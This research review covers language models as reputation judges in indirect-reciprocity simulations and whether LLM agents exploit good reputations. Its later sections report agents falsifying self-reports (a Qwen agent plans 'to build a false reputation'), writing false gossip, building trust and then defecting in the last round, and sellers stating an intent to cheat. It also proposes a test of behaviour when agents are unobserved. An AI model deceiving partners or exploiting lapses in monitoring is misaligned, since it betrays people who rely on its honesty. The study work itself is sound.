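This gives four cases, because Wei can help or refuse, and Alice can be good or bad. Pires and colleagues combined five wordings, 16 names from four regions of the world and nine settings, which ranged from no context to a recipient who needs money to eat. The combinations make 43,200 stories, or 10,800 for each case.

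The model's assessment rule is the share of "good" answers it gives in each case. Pires and colleagues set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, so a share of 0.5 means that the model approved of the donor in about half the stories, not that its answer to each story varied. The simulation nevertheless treats the share as the probability of a "good" answer in each new judgement.

### Two judges and the same hundred players

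The simulated players follow one of three strategies: always help, never help, or discriminate by helping only recipients with a good reputation. Suppose that 20 of 100 players always help, 20 never help and 60 discriminate. A donor who helps loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 5. Everyone knows everyone's reputation, and nobody makes mistakes. On average, each player is a donor once and a recipient once per round.

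In the first case, the judge condemns every refusal, as image scoring does. It always rates unconditional helpers good and cheats bad. It rates discriminating players good only if their last recipient was good, which has probability g, the share of good players in the population. So g = 0.2 + 0.6g, which gives g = 0.5. A discriminating player gets help from all the unconditional helpers and, half the time, from the other discriminating players, worth 5 × (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 2.5 units. It gives 0.5 units, for a net gain of 2. An unconditional helper receives 5 × 0.8 = 4 units and gives 1, for a net gain of 3. Players who copy the most successful strategy will therefore stop discriminating.

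If the judge instead excuses refusing a bad recipient, as in Simple Standing, discriminating players never lose their good reputation. Cheats are good only when their last recipient was bad, so the share of good players is g = 0.8 + 0.2(1 − g), or 0.83. A discriminating player now receives 4 units and gives 0.83, for a net gain of 3.17, while an unconditional helper still gains 3. This change to one of the judge's four verdicts makes discriminating the best strategy.

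In the full simulation, players occasionally compare their average gains and may copy one another. If the other player earns d units more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), or 73 percent when d is 1. Players also sometimes switch strategy at random, and donors and observers each make errors 1 percent of the time. Pires and colleagues calculated how often donors help in the long run, across all the mixtures of strategies the population passes through. The table shows their results beside the gains in the example.

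| Judge's rule | Always helps | Discriminates | Never helps | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Simple Standing | 3.00 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Stern Judging | 2.40 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Shunning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Simple Standing gives discriminating players an advantage of only 0.17 units over unconditional helpers, so the chance of copying a discriminating player is 54 percent and unconditional helpers can still spread by chance. Stern Judging also gives a bad reputation to players who help bad recipients, which widens the advantage to 0.8 units. Under Shunning, only players who help a good recipient get a good reputation. Anyone paired with a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever they do, and in the example nobody keeps a good one for long.

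### How the models' rules differ

The models mostly agreed on how good recipients should be treated. Nineteen of the 21 approved of helping a good recipient in every story or nearly every story, while Gemma 2 27B approved in 96 percent of stories and Llama 3.1 8B in 85 percent. All the models except Llama 2 7B, which called almost everybody good, usually condemned refusing to help a good recipient.

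The models disagreed about how to judge behavior toward recipients with a bad reputation. The table gives the share of "good" verdicts for selected models, with the four standard rules for comparison.

| Rule or model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple Standing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern Judging | 0 | 0 | 1 |
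| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.311 |
| Grok 2 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.145 | 0.996 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.025 | 0.838 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.250 | 0.970 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 |

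Fifteen of the 21 models approved more than 95 percent of the time when a donor helped a bad recipient, so their rules fall somewhere between image scoring and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, and its rule sustained the most cooperation. Models from the same company could judge differently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku excused 14 percent of refusals to help a bad recipient and Claude 3.7 Sonnet excused 62 percent.

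Pires and colleagues find that most model families move towards Simple Standing as they get newer or larger, and conclude that their rules are becoming better at sustaining cooperation. The figures support the first claim better than the second. GPT-4o excused refusing a bad recipient more than twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it also excused refusing a good recipient six times as often, so some of the change is leniency towards refusal in general. Pires and colleagues give a cooperation range of 0.5 to 0.75 for most models, but they take it from a chart that leaves out this leniency because it assumes models judge behaviour towards good recipients perfectly.

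Cooperation was low in simulations of GPT-4o's complete rule, which the researchers attribute to its approval of some refusals to help good recipients. In the example population, cheats gain 1.85 units under GPT-4o's rule, compared with 1.50 under Simple Standing, and the advantage of discriminating players over unconditional helpers shrinks to 0.01. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Phi-4 judge dealings with bad recipients in roughly the same way, but Gemini excuses a quarter of refusals to help good recipients while Phi-4 excuses 3 percent, and the two rules lead to very different levels of cooperation.

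### When observers disagree about the recipient

These results assume that everyone shares one opinion of each player. If people consult different models, or the same model with different information, they may disagree. Pires and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with private opinions, and the ranking reversed. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had done best with public reputations, now produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both versions.

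Stern Judging fails here because an observer approves of a donor only if they agree about the recipient. Suppose everyone discriminates and each player thinks well of a share r of the others. Two players agree about a third with probability r² + (1 − r)², which becomes the new value of r. If r starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.82, then 0.70, then 0.58, and settles at 0.5. By then a cheat is as likely to have a good reputation as a discriminating player, and giving brings no reward. Under image scoring, an observer looks only at what the donor did, so a disagreement about the recipient doesn't matter.

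### Changing the instructions

Pires and colleagues also tested whether adding any one of four sentences to the stories would change the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

- One asked the model to consider that its opinion could affect whether others help, and gave the goal of maximising cooperation. All four models moved towards image scoring. Gemini's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62 to 87 percent, and its approval of refusing one fell from 70 to 44 percent. Phi-4 and Qwen changed by no more than 6 percentage points on either.
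- Another asked whether the opinion clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged its opposite. This made the models harsher on refusals, and Gemini's approval of refusing a bad recipient fell to 30 percent.
- Asking the model what it would have done in the donor's place had mixed effects. Phi-4 excused 84 percent of refusals to help a bad recipient, up from 53 percent, while Qwen excused fewer.
- The last sentence asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as the model did. Llama's approval of helping a good recipient collapsed from 85 to 2 percent, so it condemned nearly everyone.

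The goal of maximising cooperation had the most uniform effect on the models, but it pushed them towards a rule that sustains less cooperation than Simple Standing when reputations are public. That rule would help only when opinions are private. The models seem to have taken "maximise cooperation" to mean approving of every act of help, but the simulation favours punishing cheats and, when reputations are public, also punishing those who help them.

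### Newer models and groups of three

All 21 models date from early 2025 or before. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of a three-player public goods game. Each question gave all three players' reputations and one player's action, and the model judged whether the action was acceptable. They asked each question 50 times and called the actions X and Y, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not suggest the answer.

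They compared the answers with a benchmark from their theory. Of 262,144 combinations of strategy and assessment rule, 128 kept cooperation high even when contributing was barely profitable for the group. All 128 require players to contribute if both others are good, and a good player to withhold if exactly one is bad. When cheats are rare, a group will hardly ever contain two, so a rule that required two cheats before anyone was punished would almost never lead to punishment.

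When given only the basic description, both models made judgments close to those of image scoring. Wei and colleagues then added either a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Each addition made the models more likely to approve of withholding when the other two players were both bad. When only one was bad, they approved in a minority of cases.

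Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving, but the models may have made a reasonable guess at a result that took an exhaustive search to find. Withholding in this game also deprives the third player, who has done nothing wrong, and neither addition included guidance on how to weigh that. Refusing only when everyone else is bad is also the extension of the two-player rule that Wei and colleagues call intuitive, although their analysis shows that it fails.

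The closeness to image scoring seems to contradict the trend Pires and colleagues report, in which newer models excuse more refusals. The setting could explain the discrepancy. In the 2025 stories, models were almost 40 percent less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient when the story involved something concrete, such as money, and stated the cost and benefit than when it did neither. Wei and colleagues' questions stated the cost in numbers, as a donation game does. The averages from the 2025 stories therefore probably make the models look more lenient than they would be when judging an actual donation game.

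Names also changed the models' judgments, by up to almost 10 percent. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman.

### People often decline to judge a justified refusal

The simulated players represent people who ask a model for its opinion and adopt it completely. People asked about the same kind of case often prefer not to answer. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, found that participants rated refusing a bad person as neither good nor bad. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* describes an experiment with three levels of reputation. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing usually lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged.

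Pires and colleagues' stories don't allow such an answer, because the model must choose "good" or "bad" and isn't told the donor's earlier reputation, so it cannot leave it unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to choose, mostly when the donor had refused to donate or the story left out the costs and benefits. Pires and colleagues discarded these replies as invalid, although they may be the closest to what people would say. The figures for these two models therefore cover only the stories in which they chose "good" or "bad".

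More recent models also differ from people when they judge wrongdoing. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), open models rated breaches of social norms as more wrong than people did, and overestimated observers' anger by up to 27 percent. Most of the closed models came close to the human ratings of wrongness, but Claude did not.

People do not automatically accept a machine's verdict either. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, tested this with a scenario in which an employee refuses to help a selfish colleague. They report in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* that participants who saw a single manager's verdict accepted it about equally whether the manager was human or an AI. When two managers disagreed, participants favoured the AI over the human only if the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. A model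 that excuses justified refusals might therefore influence people more than one that condemns them, but these experiments provide no evidence that people would adopt all of its judgements.

### A verdict is not a move

The language models in these studies only judge, and the simulated donors follow three fixed strategies, so we can't infer from a model's verdicts how it would act as a donor.

Peña and colleagues found that in every highly stable, cooperative combination of strategy and norm, the norm counts players as good exactly when they act as the strategy prescribes. Stern Judging meets this condition when players discriminate. Simple Standing doesn't, because it counts helping a cheat as good, while discriminating players refuse to help cheats. Most of the 21 models have the same inconsistency if they discriminate when they play, but nobody has yet measured both judgment and play in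 the same model.

Separate experiments suggest that the gap between how a model judges others and how it plays can be wide. GPT-4o approved of every donor who helped a good recipient when it was the judge, but gave almost nothing as a player in Vallinder and Hughes's populations. The instructions differed, since the players had to accumulate units and the judge had nothing at stake. However, the same difference in stakes separates praising generosity from being generous.

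## Whether agents exploit a good reputation

An agent that helps others only to earn later rewards may stop when it can get those rewards without helping. It can cheat openly, by refusing everyone and accepting whatever it still receives. It can help until others trust it and then refuse. Or it can falsify the record, for example by claiming to have given when it gave nothing. A group that quickly excludes open cheats may still have no defence against an agent that builds a good record before it starts refusing.

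### How to spend a score

Suppose Ana has an image score of +3 and donors help anyone with a score of at least 0. A gift costs the donor 1 unit and gives the recipient 2, and Ana alternates between donor and recipient. The table shows what happens if she now refuses every time she is asked to give.

| Ana's turn as donor | Her score after refusing | What she then receives | Her total | Her total had she always helped |
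|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The first three refusals save her 3 units and lose her no gifts. The fourth would save 1 unit but lose her a gift of 2, so she is better off helping instead. From then on she can alternate between helping and refusing without her reputation score falling below 0. This earns her 3 units for every two turns as donor, while a constant helper earns 2.

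This works because an image score accumulates. Under the leading eight norms, a reputation is only good or bad, and Ana loses a good one by refusing a single good recipient, however often she has helped before. She can still gain by refusing if nobody will hear of it, or if she will never be a recipient again.

### Which experiments leave room for it

An experiment can show an agent exploiting a good reputation only if it lets good conduct build up, shows that conduct to later partners and runs long enough for the agent to change its behaviour. Few of the designs do all three. In Vallinder and Hughes's populations, a donor sees only the latest of a recipient's own gifts, so a stingy gift immediately replaces a generous one. Tewolde and colleagues' agents saw three past rounds, but they usually defected against anyone who had defected in the most recent one, so earlier good conduct gave little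 protection.

Agents have more scope to exploit a good reputation when the record lasts. In the gossip games of Zhu and colleagues, recipients post public messages that range from praise to harsh criticism, and every later donor can read all of them. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had agents store opinions of one another, with scores from −1 to 1, and revise them after each encounter or piece of gossip. They report that exploitative agents became isolated, but that agents preferred to pass on good news, which could delay the consequences for an agent that began to exploit its partners.

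| Design | What partners see of an agent's own past | Can it reveal spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes's generations | its latest gift | no, because nothing accumulates |
| Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games | its last three rounds | hardly |
| Jung and colleagues' one-round test | a score the experimenters wrote | no, because the agent acts only once |
| Zhu and colleagues' gossip games | every message about it | yes, but within four turns as donor |
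| Ren and colleagues' stored opinions | a score and description that carry over | yes, if the results show each agent's conduct over time |

The schedule of Zhu and colleagues' gossip games limits each agent to four turns as donor. Nine agents play 36 rounds, one pair plays in each round, and no pair meets twice, so each agent meets the other eight once and is the donor in half of those meetings. At most, an agent could give twice to earn trust and refuse twice to exploit it.

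In the anonymous groups of five that Jung and colleagues ran, an agent could spend only the trust of its current partner.

### A cheat who never gives

In the simplest stress test, which was for open cheating, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy player set to refuse every recipient and post no messages. Agents using reasoning models criticised it in 92 percent of their encounters with it, and those using chat models criticised it less strongly. With every model tested, the other agents helped the greedy player in less than about 40 percent of cases, and they helped it less often over 30 encounters than over eight.

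Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to bad reports spreading through the group. The rate could also fall because an early gift makes up a smaller share of the possible gifts when there are more encounters. If the greedy player starts as a recipient, its first donor has no report to go on and may give. That gift is a quarter of what the player could receive in eight encounters, but only a fifteenth of what it could receive in 30, so the rate would fall even if every donor refused after the first report. Thirty encounters also require a larger group or repeat meetings, and in a repeat meeting a donor could refuse because it remembers being cheated, even without gossip.

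The greedy player is an easy opponent because it posts no messages, so donors can refuse it with no risk that it will report them. A cheat that could post messages would report every donor that refused it, and a careless reader might mistake these justified refusals for meanness.

### Two cheats who vouch for each other

In a harder test, Zhu and colleagues added two players that always refused to donate, praised each other and falsely criticised the regular agents. With most of the eight models they tested, the regular agents still earned more on average than these two attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to compare reports, discount invented criticism and refuse to donate to players who repeatedly cheat.

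But the comparison doesn't measure how much harm the attackers did. Even if their lies cut giving among the regular agents by half, those agents could still earn more than the attackers. Measuring the harm would require comparing the regular agents' earnings with and without the attack.

Two attackers may also be too few to mislead anyone who reads the whole log. Suppose there are nine players, two of them attackers, and each pair meets once. An attacker is the donor four times, at most once with its accomplice, so at least three of the four messages about it are honest complaints. A regular agent gives to at most two attackers, so at least half of the messages about it are honest. A donor that counted reports would rarely make a serious mistake. With four attackers, counting could mislead the donor, because an attacker might receive three false recommendations and only one honest complaint.

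### How agents can check a report

An agent in these games reads the public messages and has a memory of its own past rounds, so it can check some of what others write. It can't check everything, because it never meets the same partner twice. Suppose Ana gives to Cal and then reads his message that she refused. She now knows that Cal lies, and can disregard what he writes about others. Or suppose Cal refuses Ana and she later reads Ben's praise of Cal's generosity. Cal's refusal doesn't prove that he also refused Ben, but it gives her reason to doubt Ben's message.

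An agent sees each partner in only one role. When Ana is the recipient, she sees how her partner acts as a donor, and when she is the donor, she can check whether her partner reports her action truthfully. By the end of a game with nine agents, she has seen four of the others give or refuse and the other four report.

Her checks fail in several situations. Early in the game, she has no experience to compare with the messages. A player who lies only about agents she has not met can appear reliable to her. Even when she catches Cal lying about her gift, she cannot correct him in the ordinary version of the game because only recipients post messages, so later donors still read that she refused.

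### False messages that the models wrote themselves

The experimenters made the colluders lie, but in the ordinary gossip games the models also wrote some false messages without being made to. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent that had received nothing thanked the donor for cooperating. In another, a Qwen3-235B agent that had received a gift said the donor had defected and advised others not to help it.

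Neither message would bring its writer any obvious benefit, so both could be mistakes. The Qwen agent wrote that it was doing its duty by providing reliable feedback. A generous donor can lose his reputation whether a false report is mistaken or deliberate, but a mistaken report isn't evidence that an agent meant to exploit anyone.

Zhu and colleagues take the high level of cooperation in these games as evidence that gossip works despite untruthful messages. Such messages were probably rare, though, so the finding may not hold when many agents lie. When donors gave, 98 percent of the messages from chat models and 99 percent of those from reasoning models were praise. After a refusal, chat models mostly wrote neutral messages, while about three-quarters of the messages from reasoning models were harsh criticism.

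### Donors who report on themselves

Another version of the game let donors post their own account of what they had done, truthful or not, next to the recipient's. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary gossip game and of a version in which recipients could post only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning. Each figure is an average over five runs of a game that agents expected to continue indefinitely.

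| Model | Help, ordinary gossip | Help, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports | Help, unexplained 1s and 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
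| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | 26% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models and that most chat models remain honest. But their honesty rate includes reports of gifts, which a donor has no reason to deny. A better test of honesty is how often agents told the truth after refusing. GPT-4o mini's agents were truthful 91 percent of the time and helped 92 percent of the time. If they never denied a gift, they lied about practically every refusal. On the same assumption, Llama's agents also lied about nearly all of their refusals, Kimi's about two-thirds, and DeepSeek's chat version about 44 percent. Qwen's agents never helped, but 64 percent of the time they claimed they had.

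Qwen's published reasoning shows that this can be deliberate. In the first round, a donor called John decides to refuse Kate and claim that he cooperated, "to attempt to build a false reputation". He expects Kate to report the refusal truthfully, but thinks later donors won't know which of them to believe. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model choosing to falsify its own record, though John is trying to gain a good reputation without cooperating rather than exploiting one he has already earned.

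The agents that lied earned less than they had in the ordinary game. After discounting, Qwen's average earnings fell from 10.7 units to zero, and Llama's fell from 14.5 to 2.2. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategy is short-sighted. However, every agent in a group used the same model, so the liars were playing with other liars, who gave them nothing. A single Qwen agent among eight honest DeepSeek agents might have done well, at least until several recipients had contradicted it.

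DeepSeek's reasoning version and o4-mini lied least, but this doesn't establish that better reasoning makes agents honest. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which Zhu and colleagues also class as reasoning models, lied often. However, the study used the "Instruct" versions of both, a label that usually marks models that answer without extended reasoning. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 make a fairer comparison, though the chat version's results varied widely from run to run.

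### Messages with no clear content

Zhu and colleagues also claim that their system withstands uninformative gossip. The closest thing to a test of this is the version with unexplained 1s and 0s, where most models did much worse. One o4-mini donor reasoned that signals without an agreed meaning could not earn it any reward, and kept its unit. Most of the loss came from not knowing what the signals meant. When the experimenters told everyone that 1 was positive and 0 negative, o4-mini's rate of giving rose from 20 to 99 percent and Llama's from 10 to 81.

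GPT-4o mini agents, by contrast, gave 36 percent of the time when nobody could post messages and 99 percent of the time when recipients posted unexplained signals. The announcement that someone would post a public signal seems to have been enough to make them give. A cheat could exploit a group of such agents because they give without a reason to trust anyone.

### What models do when they know the last round

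An agent that knows when a game will end has a clear opportunity to exploit a good reputation. Zhu and colleagues ran a game with an announced length of 36 rounds. Three of the four reasoning models never gave, and the fourth, o4-mini, gave 2 percent of the time, so they had no good reputation to exploit. GPT-4o mini gave 96 percent of the time, so few of its agents could have refused on their last turn as donor. If all of them had, the rate would have been at most 75 percent.

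The instructions may have prevented the pattern from appearing. They explained how to reason backward from the last round, and an agent that reasons this way refuses to donate from the first round. Zhu and colleagues left the explanation out only in games without a known end.

Affonso's basic prompt had no such lesson; it gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history. With this prompt, some models did cooperate early and defect late. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 percent cooperation and stopped suddenly in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped completely in that round, whereas people typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. In the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning, words like "trust" and "reputation" were common until round 9, and "strategic" and "defect" replaced them in round 10.

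Affonso compares this to a theory by David Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds trust to exploit it at the end. The choices fit that description, but they would look the same if the model had started with no plan and defected in round 10 only because it was the last round. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A statement in round 1 that the agent will defect in round 10 would be much better evidence of a plan.

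Gemini exploited the trust of its only partner, which is a matter of direct reciprocity. The most recent models also played only against fixed programs, once per pairing.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in round 10 may also understate how often it cooperated with partners that were still cooperating with it. Some of the programs always defected, and Claude cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after a defection.

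Late defection also appears when players choose amounts. In one demonstration in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players each chose a quantity, and their joint profit was highest at 3.75 each. As the end approached, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and then to 5.25, its most profitable reply, in the last round. By contrast, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma that ended without warning after 15 rounds, with cooperation staying between 89 and 95 percent to the end. The games and models differ, but the contrast suggests that knowing when the game will end matters more than the number of rounds already played.

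### Sellers with ratings to lose

Sellers in online markets can exploit a reputation in the same way, by collecting good reviews and then shipping poor goods. Zhu and colleagues built a market with six sellers and six buyers who posted reviews. A seller who delivered low quality to a buyer of a customised product made a profit of 3 instead of 2. Sellers run by DeepSeek's reasoning version chose high quality 11 percent of the time without reviews and 99 percent with them. Kimi's rate rose from 26 to 99 percent. Almost none of these sellers exploited their reputation, but they expected the market to continue, so they had little reason to.

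*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closest to finding that agents build reputations for later use. It tested language-model sellers in a market where reputation was the only safeguard, without telling them to exploit it. It probed the sellers' thinking for signs of five kinds of manipulation, and found an intention to cheat near the end in 100 percent of cases and at the start, before buyers' feedback could catch up, in 43 percent.

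Those figures measure stated intentions, and an agent that describes a profitable exit may not carry it out. A result of exactly 100 percent may also mean that the probe led agents toward that answer. Comparing each seller's stated intention with the quality it delivered in its last few sales would show how well the probe predicts behavior.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), merchants see a rating of 0 to 5 stars and know that it affects their sales, but they have to discover from the penalty that inventing product features lowers it. The instructions also warn them that they will lose buyers if they omit an attractive feature that a rival lists. Because this warning partly prompts merchants to invent features, their first false claims are less informative than whether they stop once their ratings begin to fall.

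### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows a language-model agent that, without prompting, builds a good reputation among strangers and then exploits it. The separate pieces of evidence are Gemini's last-round defections against a familiar partner, the sellers' stated intentions, and several models' false self-reports. In the ordinary gossip game, DeepSeek's reasoning version gave at every opportunity, so its agents didn't exploit their reputations there. Models that gave 60 or 70 percent of the time could have cheated late in the game without it showing in the averages. Zhu and colleagues could check their existing data for this by comparing each agent's first turn as donor with its last.

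A dedicated test would need more turns and a controlled opportunity to cheat. Agents could play 20 turns each with a public log, without knowing when the game will end, and the experimenter could tell some of them in advance that their choices on turns 16 to 20 will not be reported. If these agents refuse to donate on those turns, they are taking advantage of not being watched, as agents do when they defect privately in one-round games. If they also give more on the first 15 turns than agents who expect reports throughout, they are probably building a reputation in order to exploit it. The test would work only if donors give more to recipients with better records, since otherwise giving more early on would not bring an agent more donations.
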